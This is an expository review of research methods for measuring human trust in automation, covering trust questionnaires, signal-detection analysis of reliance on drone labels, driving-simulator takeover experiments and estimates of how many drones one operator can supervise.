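Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

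To score the scale, the experimenter subtracts each unfavourable rating from 8 and then averages all 12 ratings. Suppose a pilot's seven favourable ratings add up to 34 and the five unfavourable ones are 2, 2, 3, 5 and 3. The unfavourable ratings become 6, 6, 5, 3 and 5, which add up to 25, so the score is 59 divided by 12, or about 4.9.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on 270 people, each of whom read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. The AI had performed well in one version of the story and badly in the other, for example by recommending a phone plan with poor reception. Average trust was 4.55 for the good car and 2.95 for the bad one, and the gaps for the other two products were similar or larger, so the scale responds to performance. A second study of 270 people found that it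 also responds to integrity, such as whether the assistant secretly favoured companies that had paid for a higher place on its list.

Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the AI. Together with age, general attitudes and the version of the story, they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in those intentions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because people rated "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" minutes apart, on similar seven-point scales, and never had to follow a recommendation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for tests against actual behaviour.

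One number is also probably not enough. McGrath and colleagues found that the favourable and unfavourable statements form two related groups, and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue that trust and distrust are distinct and that researchers should measure both. A pilot who answers 6 to everything, expressing both confidence and wariness, scores 4.3, while one who answers 4 to everything scores 4.0. These scores are close, although the first pilot may have strong and sensible views about what the drone does well and badly and the second may have none. Reporting the two groups of statements separately would show the difference. The last item, "I am familiar with the system", causes a smaller problem, because a pilot who has learned over a year to distrust the drone still gains points for knowing it well.

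On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which Schaefer designed for human-robot interaction, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be "dependable", "reliable", "unresponsive" and so on. Percentages are useful in a virtual test because the experimenter can compare some of them with the log. If a pilot expects the drone to be reliable 95 per cent of the time and the log shows 80 per cent, the pilot overestimates its reliability. The experimenter can't use the log to check other items, such as how often the drone is "friendly" or "considered part of the team".

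The scale has 40-item and 14-item versions, but the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) notes that Schaefer's paper marks only 11 of the 14 items. Researchers who report using the short version should therefore list their items. This version is short enough to use repeatedly. In the experiment reported in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants completed it at five points so that the researchers could track changes in trust.

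Even 14 questions are a long interruption during a mission, so McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three statements, about whether the person trusts the AI, feels confident in it and finds it reliable. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that approaches 1 when people's answers to different items rise and fall together, was 0.97. Alpha was this high partly because the three statements mean nearly the same thing, and a high alpha does not show that they are a good measure of trust.

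Participants can also use a short scale to rate more than one thing. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used the three items once for an AI's answers and again for the supporting information that came with them. Similarly, a pilot could rate the drone's navigation and then its target recognition, which would measure Lee and See's functional specificity directly.

Scores from different trust questionnaires are not interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues based on Lee and See's theory, and found that they measure different things. For this reason, *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two scales in its robot study. The Trust Perception Scale measures a considered judgement of performance, while the other scale, from industrial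 robotics, includes items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A pilot could easily judge the drone reliable and still feel uneasy when it flies close.

### What behaviour shows

The simplest behavioural measure of trust is the share of the drone's recommendations that the pilot accepts. When the drone acts on its own instead of giving advice, the equivalent is the number of times the pilot overrides it, or the time the pilot spends flying it by hand.

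Acceptance rates can overstate trust, because a pilot may check every target on the camera feed before accepting it and still accept them all. The experimenter can count these checks, and can also attach a penalty to each one, such as five seconds away from other work. Without a penalty, even a trusting pilot may check the feed out of habit.

A fourth measure is whether the pilot changes their decision. The pilot classifies a vehicle alone, sees the drone's answer and then decides again. This distinguishes a pilot who follows the drone from one who had already reached the same answer. But it also changes the task, because a pilot who has already thought about the picture and made a decision may be harder to sway than one who sees the drone's answer first.

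### A worked example

Suppose the drone labels 100 vehicles as launchers or trucks, and the pilot accepts or rejects each label. The drone is right 80 times.

| | Pilot accepts | Pilot rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Drone wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Because there are only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. The pilot and drone together are therefore right in 82 cases (76 plus 6). If the pilot had accepted every label without looking, they would have been right in 80, so the pilot's work gained two correct answers. Over-reliance, the share of wrong labels that the pilot accepted, is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. Under-reliance, the share of right labels that the pilot rejected, is 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent.

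The raw agreement rate of 90 per cent would not show any of this. Another pilot might also accept 90 labels, 72 of them right and 18 wrong. That pilot accepts nine in ten labels whether the drone is right or wrong, and the team gets 74 cases right, fewer than the drone would alone.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two reasons a pilot may accept a wrong label. The pilot may be unable to tell right labels from wrong ones (low sensitivity, d′) or may be inclined to accept whatever the drone reports (response bias, c). Both measures use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean.

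The first pilot accepts 95 per cent of correct labels and 70 per cent of wrong ones. The z values for these rates are 1.645 and 0.524, respectively.

- Sensitivity: d′ = 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12
- Bias: c = −(1.645 + 0.524) / 2 = −1.08

A d′ of 0, as with the second pilot, means that the pilot cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. A d′ of 1.12 is modest. The negative c means that the pilot leans towards accepting labels, and a c of 0 would mean no leaning either way.

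Some bias towards acceptance is sensible because the drone is usually right. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best bias for a pilot with this sensitivity is the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8, divided by 1.12, or −1.24. This is a stronger bias towards acceptance than the pilot already has, and even with it the team would get only about 82 cases right. Telling this pilot to be more sceptical would therefore make the results worse, despite the over-reliance of 70 per cent. The pilot needs a better way to spot the errors, such as a sharper image or a warning when the drone's confidence is low.

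The answer changes if accepting a wrong label is, say, four times as bad as rejecting a right one. The pilot's present errors, 4 right labels rejected and 14 wrong ones accepted, then have a weighted total of 4 + 4 × 14 = 60. The best bias is now 0, at which the same pilot would reject about 23 right labels and accept about 6 wrong ones, for a weighted total of about 46. Whether the pilot relies too much on the drone therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as how many of each the pilot makes.

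These figures are based on only 20 wrong labels. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the over-reliance rate runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so the experimenter could not safely conclude that this pilot over-relies more than one who scored 55 per cent. The table also does not show what the pilot would have decided alone. Some of the 14 accepted errors may be dusty trucks that the pilot would have mistaken for launchers anyway.

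### Overrides and expected loss

Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007), in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, included the stakes in a measure of overrides. Their participants supervised a simulated armed ground robot that cleared a route by firing at six enemies, and could take over with a joystick when the robot performed badly.

For each trial, the expected loss from leaving the robot in control is the probability that it fails, P, times the cost of the failure, C. The researchers add up these losses and divide by K, the number of times the operator overrode the robot:

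Relative expected loss = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K

Suppose a failure costs 10 units and there are ten trials.

| Chance of failure per trial | Total expected loss | Overrides | Relative expected loss | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 3 | Proper trust |
| 30% | 30 | 2 | 15 | Overtrust |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 2 | Proper trust |
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Undertrust |

An operator who rarely overrides a dangerous robot gets a high score, and one who constantly overrides a safe robot gets a low one. Freedy and colleagues suggest having an expert use the system first, then judging trainees by how far their results are from the expert's.

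The formula captures the idea poorly. K is zero for an operator who never overrides the robot, so the score is undefined for anyone who trusts it completely. The formula also counts overrides without regard to when they happened, so an operator could take over in all the wrong trials and still get a perfect score. It also leaves out the operator's own failures. If the robot misses 30 per cent of its targets and an operator steering over a delayed radio link would miss 40 per cent, taking over is a mistake, however large the robot's expected loss. A fairer measure would compare the expected loss from taking over with the expected loss from leaving the robot in control at each moment.

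There is also little evidence for the measure. Freedy and colleagues tried it on only one person and did no statistical analysis. That person's trials appeared to fall into clusters of overtrust, undertrust and proper trust. A modern simulator that logs the robot's plans and can replay each trial without the operator would make P much easier to estimate than it was in 2007.

### Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance

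Physiological signals are useful because they can be recorded continuously without interrupting the mission. An eye tracker shows how often the pilot looks at the drone's video and for how long. Electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active, usually a second or more after something startling or demanding. A chest strap or finger clip records heart rate and how much the interval between beats varies.

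All of these signals can change for reasons other than trust. The heart beats faster with effort, fear, excitement, movement and coffee. Skin conductance rises when the pilot doubts the drone, but also when an enemy fighter appears or a radio call comes in. A pilot who rarely looks at the drone may trust it, be too busy to check it or have forgotten it.

A signal that responds reliably to distrust can still be a poor sign of it. Suppose a pilot distrusts the drone a tenth of the time, and skin conductance rises in 80 per cent of those moments and 30 per cent of all others. In 1,000 moments there would be 80 rises with distrust and 270 without it, so only 23 per cent of the rises would coincide with distrust.

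Experimenters can better judge what caused a pilot's reaction by comparing events that differ only in what the drone does. If the pilot's pulse jumps when the drone turns towards a hillside, but not when an equally sudden radio call arrives, surprise alone is a less likely explanation. Gaze is the most useful of the three signals because looking at the drone's video is a form of checking, but experimenters still need to interpret it alongside the pilot's workload and answers.

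### Attitude and behaviour in the same test

If questionnaires and behaviour measured the same thing, either would do. The few studies that collected both suggest otherwise.

In their main experiment, Freedy and colleagues had 12 young adults complete 15 missions each, five with a robot that shot well, five with a middling one and five with a poor one. Participants rated their trust after every mission. Ratings stayed around 90 for the good robot and 85 for the middling one. Ratings for the poor robot rose from 58 to 78 over the five missions, although its performance did not improve.

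Over the same missions, the participants learned to compensate for the poorly performing robot's faults by taking control and moving it closer to its targets. Reported trust therefore rose while they became more skilled at intervening. Freedy and colleagues attribute this to participants coming to trust the robot to make predictable mistakes. The participants may also have been rating how well the mission had gone, which was improving because of their own efforts.

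First impressions also affected behaviour. Participants who started with the poor robot later drove the better ones by hand more than those who had started with a good one. Freedy and colleagues report no correlation between trust ratings and manual driving, and a sample of 12 would be too small to estimate one precisely. At that size, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

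General attitudes are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. This is the opposite of what would be expected if high scorers were more complacent.

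### Reversed decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured trust by whether participants changed their decisions when lives were supposedly at stake. The simulated drone mission covered 12 sites. At each site, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

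A robot then agreed or disagreed. It disagreed in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant chose again, gave a second confidence rating, and either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

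In the first experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 people took part online, with three on-screen robots ranging from the humanoid to a plain machine that answered in a text box.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
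| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. The physical robot was no more persuasive than its projection, and in the second experiment the reversal rate ranged only from 65.1 per cent for the plainest robot to 68.9 per cent for a talking robot without a human shape.

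Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. Their best evidence is that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions to agree with it. They report regression coefficients with magnitudes of 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. If the models are logistic, as the yes-or-no outcome suggests, an intelligence rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of reversing in the first experiment and 1.9 times in the second. In the first experiment, that would raise a 58 per cent chance of reversal to about 71 per cent. But participants rated the robot after the mission, so some may have called it intelligent to justify having followed it.

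Uncertainty also played a part. In the first experiment, people who switched to the robot's answer had an average initial confidence of 49, against 66 for those who kept their own. Those who switched averaged 48 afterwards, although strong trust in the robot should have made them more confident. In the second experiment, confidence did rise after a switch, but only from 50 to 54.

Reversing a decision to agree with the robot does not require much trust. When two judges disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, a participant should switch whenever the robot seems even slightly more likely to be right, for example if its chance of being right seems to be 60 per cent and the participant's own 55. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so it was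 reasonable for them to give way.

Participants' beliefs were wrong, but they had little chance to find out. The robot had admitted that it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them suspiciously often. But even a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time will disagree with a participant who is right 72 per cent of the time in about a third of trials, if their errors are independent. They would then disagree in six or more of 12 trials about one time in six. The experiments therefore do not show that people keep trusting a machine after seeing it fail, but they do show that people will rely on an adviser of unknown quality when they are unsure of themselves, and that much of this reliance probably reflects a belief in its competence.

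Extra groups would help separate trust in the robot from people's doubt about their own memory. One group could get a second chance to answer without advice, which would show how often people change their minds unprompted. Another could receive the same random disagreements from a source openly described as a coin toss. Others could work with robots described as right 55, 75 or 95 per cent of the time. If people changed their answers almost as often for the coin as for the robot described as most accurate, doubt about their own memory would be the main cause. If they changed their answers more often as the stated accuracy rose, trust would be the better explanation.

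## Driving-simulator experiments on taking back control

Relying on an automated car becomes dangerous when the car meets a situation its software cannot handle and the driver has to resume control. Researchers have studied this moment in well over a hundred driving-simulator experiments, most of which follow the same pattern. The car drives itself while the participant does something else, such as playing a game on a tablet. A tone or warning light then signals the participant to take over, and the simulator records what happens next.

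*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment from Delft University of Technology. The car travels at 100 km/h while the participant does an n-back task, recalling an item from a fixed number of steps earlier in a sequence. At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds into the drive, the car signals the participant to take over because it is seven seconds away from an accident on the road ahead. Each participant completes nine takeovers. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), also from Delft, the nine takeovers differ in the amount of traffic and in the participant's other task.

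Those seven seconds are the time budget, which runs from the request to the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation. Drivers using conditional automation (Level 3 on the industry's scale) may ignore the road until the request, but those using partial automation (Level 2) have to watch it throughout, even if their hands are off the wheel.

### One takeover, second by second

Many later experiments borrowed their definitions from *Take over!* (2013), in which Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested 32 BMW employees in the company's moving-base simulator. The car drove at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway, behind another vehicle. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away, revealing a crash, and a tone sounded at the same moment. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and the other half had seven.

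The table follows a driver who has seven seconds to take back control and steers round the crash without braking. The first steering input comes at 2.9 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives this as the group's average time to a first input. The earlier times and the lane change are illustrative.

| Seconds after the request | What the driver does | Distance to the crash |
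|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hears the tone while using the tablet | 233 m |
| 0.9 | Looks up at the road | 203 m |
| 1.6 | Puts both hands on the wheel | 180 m |
| 2.2 | Checks the side mirror | 160 m |
| 2.9 | Starts to steer, which switches off the automation | 137 m |
| 5.0 | Is fully in the middle lane | 67 m |
| 7.0 | Passes the crash | 0 m |
| About 23 | Holds a steady position in the lane again | Well past it |

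The last row reflects a finding in *Effect of cognitive load on drivers' State and task performance* (Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) that steering takes around 20 seconds to settle after a takeover.

Researchers take several measures from a run like this:

- **Time to look up** is 0.9 seconds. An eye tracker records when the driver's gaze leaves the tablet and when it reaches the road.
- **Time to first input**, usually called takeover time, is 2.9 seconds. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10 per cent of the way down.
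- **Time left before collision** is 7 minus 2.9, or 4.1 seconds.
- **Peak steering and braking** is the largest acceleration that the driver causes. Sideways and forward accelerations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so braking at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² gives 5 m/s². The closer this comes to the limit of the tyres' grip, the closer the car is to skidding.
- **Stability afterwards** is often the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane. A value of 0.25 metres means that the car stays within about half a metre of its average position 95 per cent of the time, if the deviations follow a normal curve.

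An international standard defines takeover time as ending at "the start of manual driving", but Liang and colleagues point out that some researchers take this to mean hands on the wheel and others the first deliberate input. The driver in the table therefore has a takeover time of either 1.6 or 2.9 seconds. The same review lists 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and finds no accepted standard among them. Some of the indicators conflict. For example, a driver who brakes violently may stay farther from the obstacle but endanger the car behind.

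### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Gold and colleagues' participants reacted sooner when they had less time. Their first input came after an average of 2.1 seconds with the five-second budget and 2.9 seconds with the seven-second one. But the five-second group then had only 2.9 seconds and 97 metres left, compared with 4.1 seconds and 137 metres for the seven-second group. To stop short of the crash from 120 km/h, a driver in the five-second group would have to brake at about 5.7 m/s², compared with 4.1 m/s² for one in the seven-second group.

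The faster group also checked their mirrors and blind spots less and braked more. Three of the 15 drivers stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak acceleration was also higher, at 6.8 m/s² compared with 5.7, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was clearer when compared with people who had been driving the same route themselves and met the same crash without a warning. Their peaks averaged only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s², although this group had just 13 usable participants.

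*The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (Goodridge, Gonçalves et al., 2026) reports a similar trade-off with partial automation. In a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, 37 drivers sat with their hands off the wheel. When the car ahead braked, they had a time budget of either three or five seconds. With three seconds, they braked after 1.16 seconds, compared with 1.28 seconds when they had five. In the next half-minute, however, they slowed harder, with an average deceleration of 3.2 m/s² rather than 1.7, and their lane position varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres rather than 0.25.

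Some of the harder braking was necessary because the car ahead also slowed much more sharply in the three-second events, so the wandering in the lane is better evidence of poor control. The researchers excluded takeovers that ended in a collision, so the averages leave out the worst outcomes.

### Warning time, other tasks, traffic and practice

The largest synthesis of the early research, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why they varied, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

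| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device instead of none | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request that participants could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |

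*Five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers with more time may take longer because they don't need to hurry. Drivers may check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The slowest response does not show that the driver needed 25 seconds.

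The effect also depends on what drivers are doing beforehand. Goodridge and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of time budget added about 0.3 seconds to response time. In their own experiment, two extra seconds added only 0.13 seconds. They suggest that the earlier figures are higher partly because the meta-analyses include higher levels of automation, where drivers have less need to watch the road.

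For other tasks, whether they occupy the hands or eyes seems to matter most. Goodridge and colleagues had drivers do a spoken n-back task during one of the two drives. Ratings of mental demand rose from 39 to 79 out of 100, and the drivers' gaze spread about half as far from side to side, but the task had no consistent effect on reaction time or braking. Phone conversations could still be harmful, because braking for a car that looms up ahead is close to automatic. The researchers expect a demanding conversation to do more harm when the driver has to choose between lanes.

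In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, as reported by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic, 3.32 seconds in medium traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Most of the increase came between light and medium traffic, perhaps because drivers have to check the next lane as soon as there is a fair chance of finding a car in it.

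Practice makes a large difference between the first takeover and the second, but it may not matter much after that. Goodridge and colleagues gave each driver 20 takeover requests and found no effect of their order. All the drivers had taken over once in a practice session, so the fastest learning probably happened before the recorded trials.

*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that drivers generally responded faster to requests to take back control when the signal was a vibration rather than visual, especially when they were busy with a visual task. Combining vibration with other signals could improve responses further.

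Carmakers want to know how long the time budget should be. Liang and colleagues compared the budgets that researchers had recommended with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, with 6 seconds of the recommended budget left, so the review suggests that the extra time should be two to three times the takeover time. This is weak support for a design rule, because in eight of the ten studies the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one. The average therefore partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. A budget may also be too long, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

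The average takeover time is also a poor basis for a safety limit, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that published averages often leave out participants who never responded.

### Failures without a warning

A car can alert the driver to take over only if its software detects the problem. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the car keeps driving as normal until the driver intervenes. Researchers call this a silent failure.

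When the system requests a takeover, takeover time is counted from the tone and measures how quickly the driver reacts. In a silent failure, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. A driver with excellent reflexes who is looking at a phone may never respond, while a slow but attentive one may act before the danger is obvious. Silent-failure experiments therefore mainly test monitoring. Without a tone, it is also difficult to decide when to start timing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) addresses this problem in everyday driving, where many interventions follow no request, by counting back from the moment the automation disengaged.

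In a conference paper on silent failures with partial automation, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found a much larger difference than any in the table of warned takeovers. Drivers with hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with hands off after 8.5 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted out of its lane. The time needed to move the hands cannot explain the 4.8-second gap, since Goodridge and colleagues' drivers reached the wheel within about 1.4 seconds of a request. Most of the extra delay probably came from noticing the failure later, and drivers holding the wheel may have felt the steering change.

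Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, tested silent steering failures and found that drivers who were looking away at another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

A display might help drivers notice what the car has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers. Each driver met six silent failures, such as the car missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. Depending on the group, the windscreen showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line for its planned path, both or neither. Drivers could notice a failure by seeing a pedestrian without a box or a planned path that ran through a pedestrian.

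The displays appeared to improve takeovers by raising situation awareness. Boxes raised awareness most, while showing the planned path raised trust most. A carmaker that chose the most trusted display might therefore not choose the one that best helps drivers spot a mistake. This evidence is tentative because the researchers also split the drivers between day and night conditions, leaving about six people for each combination of display and lighting. The drivers also rated their own situation awareness, and such ratings may be too generous. In *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, Downes (2025) describes a Macquarie University study which found that people using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

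Silent failures are also hard to repeat convincingly. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation overtakes a series of vehicles but fails to detect one motorcyclist and will hit that rider unless the participant steps in. The researchers varied the positions of the vehicles and the motorcyclist between trials so that participants could not learn where the danger would be. But after one or two trials, participants could still learn to watch every motorcyclist, and ordinary drivers would not have had those trials to learn from.

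### Helping a driverless car from a distance

A driverless car may need help from a remote operator, for example when roadworks block its lane. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) simulated this job with 23 participants. Each tried three ways of guiding a car past roadworks (path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance) and handled up to four requests at once.

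A remote operator's job differs from a driver's in almost every respect that takeover experiments measure. A driver is already in the car, can feel it move and has a few seconds to act. A remote operator may know nothing about the car until its request for help arrives, and has to work out the situation from a screen. The operator can then give the car a route and leave the steering to its software. If the car has stopped safely, a one-second delay hardly matters, but a wrong instruction could send it into roadworks.

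When one operator helps several cars, queues matter more than the operator's reaction time. If four cars request help at the same moment and each case takes 30 seconds, the last car waits 90 seconds before the operator looks at it. Useful measures therefore include the time to resolve a request, the share of correct instructions and the longest wait, none of which can be worked out from drivers' takeover times.

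Some remote operators only watch for hazards. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had people supervise autonomous ground and aerial vehicles. Touch-based cues, alone or combined with visual ones, improved participants' ratings of their own situation awareness without adding to their workload.

Simulators may work better for studying remote operators than drivers. Remote operators already sit safely at a desk and look at screens, so even a simple laboratory can reproduce most of their equipment. A long shift is harder to reproduce, as is the knowledge that there are passengers in the car.

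### Participants who expect trouble and know they are safe

People who volunteer for a takeover experiment know that something is going to happen. At Delft, the request to take over came less than a minute into each of nine sessions, whereas a driver on a real motorway might go for hours without one. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this affects how quickly people take over, since they were about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request and one second faster the second time they took over.

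The best remedy is a long, uneventful drive that ends in a single surprise. Gold and colleagues came close to this by giving each participant only one emergency, hiding the crash behind another vehicle and telling participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. They still had to exclude four of the 32 participants, who reacted differently because the crash had caught their attention. Everyone had also seen the takeover request in a practice drive, and 14 minutes is short compared with a motorway journey. Telling people that the system is flawless may overcorrect, because few real owners would trust their car so completely.

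Other designs keep several events but make them harder to predict. In each drive, Goodridge and colleagues mixed four emergencies with six requests that involved no danger, so participants could not tell from the tone whether they would have to brake. They could still learn that each request came after about two minutes of automated driving. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 drivers completed three drives of about 15 minutes each without being told the system's limits. The automation failed either early or late in the last drive. Drivers who experienced the late failure had more time beforehand to get used to relying on the car.

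Testing each driver only once keeps the takeover a surprise but yields less data. Goodridge and colleagues obtained 241 usable takeovers from 37 people, whereas Gold and colleagues obtained 28 from 28. A single-event study of that size can show a large difference between two warning times, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters. Even if none of 28 drivers crashed, the true crash rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

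None of these designs makes participants feel that they are in danger, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a low sense of risk could make people slower to take over, which would partly cancel the effect of expecting an event. It could also make them more willing to swerve into a lane they have not checked. Researchers can add some real risk with a Wizard of Oz test, which uses a real car with a hidden driver. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, used such a car with experienced driving assessors. But no ethical experiment can put an unsuspecting driver seven seconds from a real crash, so there is no direct substitute for the simulator in studying the most dangerous takeovers.

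## Experiments with operators of simulated drones and robots

Armed forces want one person at a console to supervise several drones or ground robots. Much of the research on whether this can work uses simulated vehicles.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The standard estimate starts from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to put it right when it needs help, including the time to understand the problem. The formula is:

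Number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 50 seconds before it needs help, and the pilot takes 10 seconds to help it, the pilot has time to help five others while that drone flies alone. One pilot can therefore handle 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 drones.

With six drones, however, the pilot would be busy for the whole mission. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below 70 per cent, this pilot could control at most four drones. Two drones may also need help at once, and the one that has to wait may fly into danger.

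Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

Number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone also waits 15 seconds for attention, the answer falls to 50 / (10 + 15) + 1 = 3. Some of this waiting happens in a queue, while the operator helps another drone. The rest happens because the operator has not noticed that the drone needs help.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them serving officers or officer trainees, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning display. The simplest was a table of times, and another showed the same information as a timeline. A third added suggestions for avoiding busy periods. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed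 the action within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including these waits reduced the estimated number of drones one person could control by 36 per cent for the most automated display and by up to 67 per cent for the others. People who received suggestions became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Three people per display are too few to rank the designs, but the result suggests that advice can also distract operators.

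Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so the lower estimates are calculations. Nobody checked them by giving people two drones or six.

The adjusted formula also counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time. In the example, each drone spends 50 seconds of a 75-second cycle alone, 15 waiting and 10 with the operator. Three drones would therefore occupy the operator for only 30 seconds in every 75, or 40 per cent of the time. The answer of 3 is the number of drones at which, on average, one is either waiting or getting help at any moment. Whether that is acceptable depends on the mission, because waiting does little harm if a drone can circle safely, but a drone heading for a missile site cannot wait at all.

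Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to predict. Waiting times measured with four drones will overestimate the wait with two and underestimate it with eight. Both versions of the formula also assume identical vehicles that work independently, so neither applies directly to a pilot coordinating a scout drone with a ground robot.

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried placing simulated robots at random and timing how long each one ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. This consistently overestimated neglect time. In practice, people redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they set it short, easy goals because they did not trust it to get round obstacles. The number of vehicles a person can supervise therefore depends partly on trust. If a pilot insists on attending to each drone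 every 20 seconds, although it could fly alone for 50, the basic formula gives 3 drones instead of 6.

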